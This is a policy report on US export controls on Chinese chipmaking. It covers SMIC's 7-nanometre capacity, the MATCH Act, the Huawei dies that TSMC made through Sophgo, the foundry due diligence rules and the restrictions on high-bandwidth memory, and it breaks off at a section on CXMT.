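In August 2023 Huawei started selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying who had made its processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process. The finding embarrassed Washington, because less than a year earlier BIS had restricted supplies to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. TSMC had shown five years before that DUV machines could make 7-nanometre chips, and SMIC had bought plenty of them, so the processor should not have been a great technical surprise.

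In December 2025 TechInsights examined the processor in a newer Huawei phone, the Mate 80 Pro Max, and found that SMIC had made it with a denser process, which TechInsights called N+3. It judged N+3 to be an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020, so this evidence suggests that SMIC was more than five years behind.

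SMIC does not publish its yields for these processes. The best-known outside figure is from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year before. If the 40% figure refers to single dies of about 660 square millimetres, the simple formula above gives 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about half the earlier rate. That would be respectable, but outsiders cannot check it, and Huawei also got some of its dies from TSMC.

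The evidence for 2026 is better on demand than on yield. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was still China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry that summer. It was running at 93.7% of capacity and raising prices. About 15 Chinese chip companies were competing for its advanced lines, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. SMIC reportedly planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity that year.

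SMIC's record sales are weaker evidence about its output of AI accelerators than they seem. Its revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive credited AI-related demand, but the products he named were power-management, speciality memory and controller chips, which factories generally make with older processes. The 93.7% figure also covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older chips.

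IFP's low estimate of China's AI chip output in 2026 is a better guide to the controls' effect on AI. SMIC can make AI chips, but so far it makes far too few.

### Stockpiles, spare parts and neighbouring factories

Critics of the controls point out that SMIC did all this largely with foreign machines. Chinese factories bought heavily before each deadline, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. By 2026 ASML expected China to provide only about 20% of its total sales (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Lithography machines can run for twenty years or more with maintenance, so the earlier purchases will be useful for a long time.

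US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for models they can no longer sell there. ChinaTalk calls this a major gap in the controls. The toolmakers station full-time staff in the factories to calibrate machines and swap parts, and some experts think the equipment would be useless within a year without these workers.

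ChinaTalk itself doubts that. The engineers who do the work are mostly Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and they could do the same job for a Chinese employer at a higher salary. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, and the main suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts for many tools. Nobody seems to know how long a Chinese factory could keep its ASML machines running this way, but it would probably be more than a year and not indefinitely.

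Chinese toolmakers still buy foreign parts for their new machines, so a control that covers only complete machines helps them compete with the companies whose exports it restricts.

The remaining gap comes from regulating factories one at a time. Most machines used for 7-nanometre chips can also make 28-nanometre chips, so a buyer can plausibly claim to need them for the older kind. The research firm SemiAnalysis accused toolmakers of selling almost their whole range to China on such assurances. It also reported that SMIC had two neighbouring buildings in Shanghai, one restricted and one not, joined by a bridge that could carry wafers. If that is right, a machine delivered legally to the unrestricted building could work on wafers from the restricted one. Industry sources also described shell companies to CSIS. Both reports make it doubtful that a supplier can learn much from the address on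 an order.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would address these gaps. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced it on 2 April 2026. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill six days later, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on 22 April, according to The Next Web.

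The original bill would have barred sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, whether for old or advanced chips. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, it also would have restricted every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The restrictions on SMIC would then no longer depend on which of its buildings received a machine.

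Its other main purpose was to make allied governments adopt the same rules, on this timetable:

1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, US agencies list the machines and factories it covers. They also start negotiating with allied countries that make such machines.
2. Within 150 days, they either certify that all those countries have matched the American controls or tell Congress which have not.
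3. For the countries that have not, they extend US jurisdiction to the machines, their components and their servicing.
4. They can postpone the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.

In effect, the third step would withdraw the exemption that BIS gave the Netherlands and Japan in 2024. The timetable could also give Chinese factories up to eight months to buy machines before the controls began. The drafters evidently foresaw this, since agencies that want the postponement must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

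Lawmakers have softened the bill since April. Tom's Hardware reports that they dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, and that a later version kept the licence requirement for servicing but not the blanket presumption that officials would refuse. The second change is a large concession, because the gap that ChinaTalk considers most important will stay open if officials approve most servicing licences.

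Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, says the version of the act in the House's defence bill is weaker than the original. He says it would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies may now export to China, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Until the text of the defence bill appeared on 8 December, it seemed the act might slip to 2027. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had said the act was too broad and needed changes first.

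ChinaTalk argues that a statute would make the controls almost impossible for a president to reverse. Under the House bill as introduced, that protection would expire after five years, and any president would have a good deal of discretion over licences and enforcement in the meantime.

### What the allies object to

The Dutch government told Politico in November that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. It argues mainly that the Netherlands has the sovereign right to decide what Dutch companies export. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the bill in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation. Japanese toolmakers such as Canon,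 Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose sales in China.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so that must be close to all of its Chinese sales. The estimate is therefore a worst case and probably too high for the softened bill.

Supporters reply that Washington has relied on requests since the Biden administration, while American toolmakers gave up servicing work that their foreign rivals kept. They have a point about the unfairness, but compulsion could backfire. ChinaTalk recalls that in 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. The newsletter thinks the two allies would give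 way more easily this time, because the act threatens a few companies' sales rather than national energy supplies, and because both countries already accept American jurisdiction over machines shipped from elsewhere. The Senate companion bill relies more on incentives and describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objected in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for DUV machines. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little commercial reason to use an unproven local machine, and toolmakers improve their products by working with customers who use them. However, Beijing has reportedly told chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, so Chinese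 machines will get customers with or without the act. The act would mainly affect what Chinese factories can do while they wait for better local machines.

### How good are China's own machines?

China's toolmakers are strongest in deposition and etching, where the main companies are NAURA, AMEC and Piotech. ChinaTalk judges their technology to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. Their machines may process fewer wafers an hour than Tokyo Electron's, and the companies could not quickly build enough of them to replace the foreign machines already installed. Even so, an embargo on etching tools alone would now mostly delay Chinese factories rather than stop them.

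Lithography is much further behind. The state-backed company SMEE has worked on an immersion DUV machine for years. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. A machine in testing is still a long way from processing thousands of wafers a day with alignment errors of a nanometre or two. ChinaTalk suggests that if China's ASML machines stopped working, the country might be unable to make advanced chips for some years.

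Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for making a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to machines that customers used to make commercial chips, although the Chinese team already knows that the design works.

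*China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) argues that China may not need to wait for EUV to catch up in chips, and calls the expansion of Chinese factories "near-frenzied". The optics allow this in principle, since quadruple patterning would bring a DUV machine's theoretical limit down to about 18 nanometres, finer than a single EUV exposure. With enough machines, a factory can also make up for poor yields by processing more wafers. But TSMC was already making 2-nanometre chips by the end of 2025, and each generation that SMIC reaches with DUV will take more steps per wafer than the last. Yu's forecast is therefore more convincing for phone processors, or for accelerators a few years old, than for large numbers of the newest AI chips.

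## How did Huawei obtain chips from TSMC, and what must foundries check now?

SMIC made only some of the dies in Huawei's Ascend processors, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. TSMC made others, probably two to three million, while US rules barred it from supplying Huawei. The orders came from another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denies dealing with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS responded by telling foundries to treat almost every advanced chip as a restricted AI chip until a trusted party vouched for it. In November 2026, it withdrew most of the ways to vouch for a Chinese customer's chip, even one meant for a phone or a television.

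### How Huawei lost its main chipmaker

BIS put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, after a US indictment accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran. Huawei denied the charges. The listing cut the company off from many American suppliers but had little effect on TSMC, which concluded that its chips contained too little US content to come under the EAR. Huawei provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue that year.

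In May 2020 BIS closed that gap with a foreign direct product rule for chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries that September. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy a standard processor from a firm such as MediaTek of Taiwan.

The rule worked only if TSMC knew that a chip was for Huawei. Other Chinese design firms could still order 7-nanometre chips that were below the limits for AI accelerators, and TSMC relied heavily on its customers to tell it what they had designed.

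### The die in the Ascend processor

In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors, according to a letter to BIS from the House Select Committee on China (2026). The design matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, an affiliate of the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, informed the US government and said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

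Sophgo said that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and that it had sent TSMC a report to prove this. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei, but that is still an allegation. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, which officials can do without a trial. Sophgo's denial would be consistent with a third company having passed the dies on, but it is harder to explain why Sophgo would have ordered a die that suited Huawei's processor.

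TSMC then reviewed its other customers. In November 2024, on instructions from BIS, it stopped making AI chips at 7 nanometres and below for Chinese companies. Two months later, it reportedly cut off PowerAIR, a Singapore firm, over similar suspicions.

Published estimates of the number of dies differ by almost a million:

- Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government officials had put it at more than two million.
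- Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters the next month that it was nearly three million.
- SemiAnalysis arrived at about 2.9 million and valued the wafers at roughly $500 million.

Moolenaar's letter refers to "millions" of dies but cites SemiAnalysis, so it isn't a separate estimate.

The value of the wafers offers a rough check. At $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer, a commonly quoted price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. The Ascend die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on each wafer, for a total of four million. At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 51% working dies, or 2.1 million. Half as many defects gives 72%, or 2.9 million. The low and high estimates could therefore describe the same orders with different assumptions about yield. Huawei could also have used some partly faulty dies, which makes the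 higher figure a little more plausible.

TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion, a figure Moolenaar was still citing in August 2026. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, in this case twice $500 million.

### Why TSMC could miss it

The order was probably illegal even if Huawei was not involved. Huawei rated its original Ascend 910 at 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 5,120. If the newer die was at least as fast, it exceeded the limit in force for every Chinese customer since October 2023.

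BIS had required foundries to treat a product that would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, and to investigate before shipping. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die the size of the Ascend's could hold about 60 billion. But a packaging company adds the memory later, so a foundry that ships bare dies may never see it.

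BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives further reasons why foundries struggled. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are fast enough to be restricted. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and the file doesn't reliably show how fast the finished chip will be anyway. BIS therefore based its tests on the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, because these are harder to fake.

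### The foundry rule step by step

Companies had to comply with the foundry due diligence rule from 31 January 2025. It applies to foundries and to OSATs, the companies that package and test chips under contract. They work through these steps:

1. The company checks how the chip is made. If it is a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with three-dimensional transistors, the company must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. It then needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption.
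2. It checks who designed the chip. If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the presumption falls away, and the designer's own account of the chip's performance decides its classification.
3. For any other designer, it checks who packages the chip. This must be either the foundry itself, at a site outside China and the other D:5 countries, or an OSAT on a list approved by BIS.
4. The packager attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the product has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
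5. If nobody can give that attestation, the chip needs a licence.

Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. Authorised designers have a looser, temporary status. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and have no parent company in a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

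This second status was due to become much narrower on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer will have to apply for approval and can count as authorised for only 180 days while it waits.

The first list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor, but none were Chinese. Chinese designers could not become approved or authorised either, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out, so their only practical option was to have a non-Chinese packager vouch for their chips.

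### A chip that passes and one that fails

Foundries estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The limit applies to the total for the package.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, has TSMC make it at 7 nanometres, and hires Amkor to package it in South Korea. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, the count is 9.1 billion. If Amkor attests to this count, TSMC can ship the chip without a licence under the January 2025 rule. Phone processors can have more transistors and still pass. Xiaomi's XRING O1 of 2025, which TSMC makes at 3 nanometres, has 19 billion.

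The same company then designs an AI die of 300 square millimetres. Each die has 27.3 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but the company wants Amkor to put two of them in one package with high-bandwidth memory, for a total of 54.6 billion. Amkor cannot give the attestation, so TSMC needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

High-bandwidth memory will affect whether chips with just over 30 billion transistors exceed the limit. By this method, a single die of 360 square millimetres has 32.8 billion transistors, so in 2027 it will be above the limit only with the memory.

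Sophgo's order would also have failed the test. Sophgo, a Chinese firm, wanted a 7-nanometre die with room for about 60 billion transistors, and that alone would have required a licence, whether or not anyone discovered a link to Huawei.

The transistor limit is only a rough guide to speed. At 7 nanometres, 30 billion transistors take up about 330 square millimetres. A die of that size with the A100's performance density of 6.0 would have a TPP of nearly 2,000, enough to fall under 3A090.a. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That may be true of most orders, but a designer trying to get around the controls would aim for a chip like this one.

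### Could subsidiaries abroad still order from TSMC?

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the guidance left open whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries* (2026), this meant Chinese companies could use foreign subsidiaries to order AI chips from TSMC.

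In August, Moolenaar similarly worried that a foundry might conclude it could send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He asked BIS to say plainly that the rule was in force.

Neither man offered evidence that a Chinese company had used the legal opening they described. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. They had good reason to, since TSMC faced a possible $1 billion penalty. Its most advanced lines were also reportedly sold out through 2028, which would have made a large new order difficult for anyone. But McGuire was right that such an important control should not have depended on foundries' caution.

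### What changed on 19 November 2026

BIS settled the question with the same rule that restricts remote access to chips in data centres. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry rule. BIS (2026) announced the package as a remote-access measure and did not mention foundries. Morrison Foerster says parts of it were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries.

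The most detailed account of the change is in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, by 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. For some designers, an attestation from the foundry or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption. The change affects any designer that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in one of these places:

- countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia
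- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

A company now needs approved or authorised status to avoid the licence requirement. A company with a Chinese parent cannot get either, so it needs a licence for every logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below, however few transistors the chip has. The Shenzhen company's phone processor passed in January 2025 but now fails. A genuine Singaporean start-up can apply for approval, but it may have to wait.

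The new rule reportedly aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in South-East Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit. It addresses both methods by ignoring the transistor count and considering the parent company as well as the designer's address. It also closes the loophole McGuire described for subsidiaries whose ownership is visible. A company that hides its Chinese owners behind a front in Taiwan or Europe could still present itself as an authorised designer, at least until the end of the year.

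TSMC immediately halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers get US licences, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Samsung also told Chinese customers that it was pausing some shipments. The Financial Times named ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun among those customers, according to 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026), though not all their chips are affected and nobody has confirmed how many are.

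The likely result for AI chips is even more demand for SMIC's scarce 7-nanometre capacity. Much of the immediate harm will be to other products. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for smartphones, televisions and cars among those at risk. One industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license phone chips but that the delays could disrupt production considerably. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

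### What foundries say about cost and proof

Most of the industry's complaints about the January 2025 rule arise because foundries know the process and area of every die they make but can't see what happens to it after it leaves. SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes a circular requirement. Before a foundry may ship a wafer to an approved packager, it needs the packager's attestation about the finished chip, but the packager hasn't received the wafer yet and can only attest to what it plans to make.

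Small orders were another problem. Foundries often put several customers' prototypes on one wafer to share the cost, and each design needs its own paperwork, even for a few hundred dies. SIA asked BIS to exempt these wafers, or at least up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. It wanted the same for test chips that foundries make to check their own processes. These requests are reasonable because a few hundred dies would add little computing power to an AI data centre.

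SIA also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only keep the layers of a chip even, out of the count. This request is harder to grant because the official count is based on area and so includes the dummies automatically. Leaving them out would require someone to examine the customer's design, which BIS chose the area-based method partly to avoid.

The paperwork falls mainly on the foundries. They must collect a vetting form from each authorised designer, look into any suspicious answer and send BIS the quarterly reports. CSIS, in an analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, says the rule affected far more chips than the industry had expected and doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce it. The November changes will add to the agency's work because it will now receive applications for ordinary phone and car chips as well as AI chips.

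SIA's most useful proposal was to exempt chips that have fewer than 10 billion transistors, no high-bandwidth memory and no fast connections between dies. This would now exempt many of the television and car chips covered by the November rule, but not a processor as large as Xiaomi's. To replace one Ascend die, a Chinese company would need at least seven of the exempt chips, which would have to exchange data over ordinary, much slower links.

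## Why did high-bandwidth memory become a control target?

Chinese companies could design AI accelerators, and SMIC could make some of the dies, but no Chinese company could supply the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside them. Chinese companies bought it legally, mostly from South Korea, until the end of 2024, when BIS began requiring a licence for nearly all of it. Huawei had stocked up in advance, which limited the effect for a while. By late 2026 the memory was so scarce that Chinese chip designers were paying unofficial sellers several times the normal price, and most of what China's best-placed manufacturer was producing reportedly did not work.

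### Why long conversations need fast memory

As the H20 showed, a chip that is writing text can spend much longer reading the model's parameters than doing arithmetic. It also has to read the key-value cache, a set of intermediate results that the model stores for every token already in the conversation to avoid recomputing them. The chip reads the whole cache each time it writes a new token, so a long document slows down every word of the answer.

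Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters keeps 163,840 numbers in memory for each token of context. At two bytes each, they take up about 0.33 megabytes, so a 100,000-token conversation, roughly the length of a novel, needs 33 gigabytes. The parameters fill another 70 gigabytes if the operator stores them at 8 bits each.

In September 2025 Huawei announced two kinds of memory for its next Ascend processors. One would give a chip 1,600 GB/s of bandwidth and the other 4,000 GB/s. Dividing the bandwidth by the amount of data to read gives the highest possible speed for a single user:

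| | 1,600 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation (70 GB to read per token) | 23 tokens a second | 57 tokens a second |
| 100,000-token conversation (103 GB to read per token) | 16 tokens a second | 39 tokens a second |

A faster processor would not improve any of these figures. When a system serves several users at once, each reading of the parameters can serve all of them, but each user has a separate context, so the operator needs a lot of memory as well as fast memory. Ten conversations of this length would need 328 gigabytes for context alone, more than twice what either of Huawei's planned chips can hold.

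Ordinary memory chips can provide the capacity an AI accelerator needs, but not the bandwidth. Bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each one. A graphics memory chip in a gaming card has 32 connections that each carry 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 112 GB/s. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that provided most of the industry's HBM revenue in 2026, has 1,024 slower connections that together carry up to about 1,200 GB/s. Four stacks are enough for a 4,000 GB/s accelerator, which would otherwise need 36 graphics memory chips.

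### How a stack is built

Manufacturers get so many connections into a small area by running them vertically through the silicon. They build a stack in roughly this order:

1. The factory makes dies of DRAM, or working memory. It etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias.
2. It grinds down the back of the wafer from about 775 micrometres to 50 or less, thinner than most human hairs. A last etching step exposes the ends of the vias.
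3. It cuts out the dies and bonds 8 or 12 of them on top of one another, usually with tiny bumps of solder that join each via to the one below.
4. At the bottom goes a base die, which contains control circuits instead of memory and passes data between the stack and the processor.

Joining the finished stack to the processor is a separate job for a packaging company.

Thin silicon bends easily, and a die that warps by a few micrometres can leave some of its bumps unconnected. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so small losses add up quickly. If each layer succeeds independently, the share of working stacks is the success rate per layer multiplied by itself once for every layer:

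| Success rate per layer | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

If each layer has a 90% chance of being made correctly, a manufacturer will discard almost three-quarters of its 12-die stacks, including many good dies. Makers test dies before stacking and build in spare connections, so actual losses do not match this estimate exactly.

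Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Washington therefore had to deal with one ally, South Korea, and one US company.

### The December 2024 rule

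The 2022 and 2023 rules left memory largely unrestricted. Chinese firms kept buying HBM in huge volumes, as CSIS points out, and Huawei's main supplier was Samsung. This was a large gap in a policy meant to stop China from making its own accelerators. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM and that restricting it would slow their production.

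The rule uses "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Stacks with a density above 2 need a licence for China. BIS chose density because manufacturers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by selling smaller stacks, and a chip designer could have used more of them at little extra cost. The next table uses typical published speeds and approximate areas.

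| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory chip (GDDR7) | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | Outside the HBM rule |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Licence needed, unless the exception applies |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| HBM3E | 1,229 | 110 | 11.2 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

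Ordinary memory is far below the limit, and BIS said that every HBM stack then in production was above it. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because both companies use American chipmaking machines. BIS presumes that it will approve applications for buyers in China that have neither their headquarters nor a parent company in China or another D:5 country, so a Korean or American firm with a plant in China has a good chance of a licence.

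The threshold is 2, as the law firm Cleary confirms. CSIS gives it as 3.3, which is the upper limit of a licence exception for older memory. Officials told CSIS that they meant to let HBM2, a type that dates from 2016, continue to reach China under strict checks. It is a little uncertain whether all HBM2 falls within that limit. A faster version that runs at 307 GB/s would come out at about 3.3 using the area in the table, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted that manufacturers' exact stack areas were hard to establish.

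The exception is narrow. Under BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, the seller must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and must not have a Chinese parent. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, not through a distributor, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. That site cannot be a Chinese plant that also makes advanced chips. The finished product must also fall below the limits for AI accelerators, which rules out Ascend chips.

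BIS set unusually strict accounting rules for memory that was already eight years old. If neither an American nor an allied company runs the packaging site, the finished chips must go back to the memory's exporter, who counts the stacks in them. For example, if a Korean company sends 10,000 stacks to a Chinese packager and gets back chips containing 9,850, the gap is 1.5%, above the 1% that BIS allows. The exporter must then stop supplying that packager and the chips' designer until it can explain the gap. If it cannot, it must report the gap within 60 days of noticing it.

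### What Huawei bought before the ban

The HBM controls and the equipment provisions had the same compliance date, 31 December 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). Buyers had months of warning because news that Washington was considering a ban had come out in the summer, and Chinese companies were already stockpiling. Reuters reported at the time that Chinese companies provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

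The best-known estimate of Huawei's stockpile comes from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in April 2025 that the company had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. This is consistent with what is known about the processor dies. Each 910C contains two, so the stockpile would serve 3.25 million dies, slightly more than the two to three million that TSMC probably made. Huawei seems to have secured enough memory for all its TSMC dies, with some left for those made by SMIC. Samsung and Huawei have not published the quantities, so the total remains one research firm's estimate.

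If the estimate is right, the rule could not have limited Huawei's output much in the first year after it took effect. It was probably more effective against companies that had bought less, and against newer designs. Most of the demand in 2024 was for HBM2E, which is too slow for some of Huawei's later plans. Even eight stacks at 460 GB/s each provide 3,680 GB/s, less than the 4,000 GB/s that Huawei announced for the faster of its two new memories.

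By the autumn of 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production, Reuters reported. Part of that increase probably had nothing to do with the rule, because memory was scarce and expensive worldwide that year. But buyers outside China were allowed to order from the three leading suppliers.

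### Memory that arrives attached to a processor

The HBM rule covers stacks shipped on their own, but not memory already packaged with a processor. BIS reasoned that the combined product already has its own classification. An H100, for example, needs a licence because of its processing speed, regardless of its memory. BIS thought a product too slow to need a licence was unlikely to matter for AI. It also wanted to avoid restricting the occasional consumer device that contains HBM.

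The distinction had odd results from the beginning. Until Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia could sell a Chinese company that chip with 96 gigabytes of HBM3, while Samsung could not sell the same company a single stack of the memory. This made some sense at the time, because a buyer who wanted the memory for another chip would have had to take apart a product worth thousands of dollars, but it makes less sense if the memory is attached to a processor worth almost nothing.

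That is now happening, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026. It describes a trade in restricted Korean memory attached to processors too weak to need a licence. One participant told The Information that he owned a company that designs such processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. The trader is unnamed, and no court has tested his account. But SemiAnalysis had described a similar trade in April 2025, so regulators had more than a year and a half to consider the problem.

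The rule in the Federal Register is stricter than Tom's Hardware implies when it asks whether this is smuggling at all if it is technically legal. The rule exempts only packages whose dominant function is processing, and it still controls memory permanently fixed to a die that serves as its interface. A processor that exists only to carry memory into China would be hard to defend under that test. A seller who knows the memory is meant for Huawei also faces separate rules restricting sales to that company. Enforcement is difficult because a customs officer, or even the memory's manufacturer, may see only a cheap and apparently lawful chip.

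Nobody knows how much memory enters China this way. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a broker in Shenzhen put the current price at about $4,000, apparently for a single stack. Reuters' sources say that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. These prices suggest that the trade is far too small to meet Chinese demand, since a plentiful supply would have lowered them. They also give traders a strong reason to continue.

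BIS could close much of the gap by restricting finished chips according to their memory bandwidth, regardless of how fast they compute. The H20 letter of April 2025 did something like this, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. A general rule would also restrict some networking and scientific processors that have little to do with AI, but it would still be worthwhile if the November report is even roughly accurate.

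### Can CXMT replace the Korean suppliers?

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the country's best hope of replacing imports. It was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global DRAM revenue. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* reports that the company listed its shares in Shanghai in 2026 and had revenue of ¥269 billion in the first nine months of the year.

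Reports disagree about how far CXMT has got with HBM3E:

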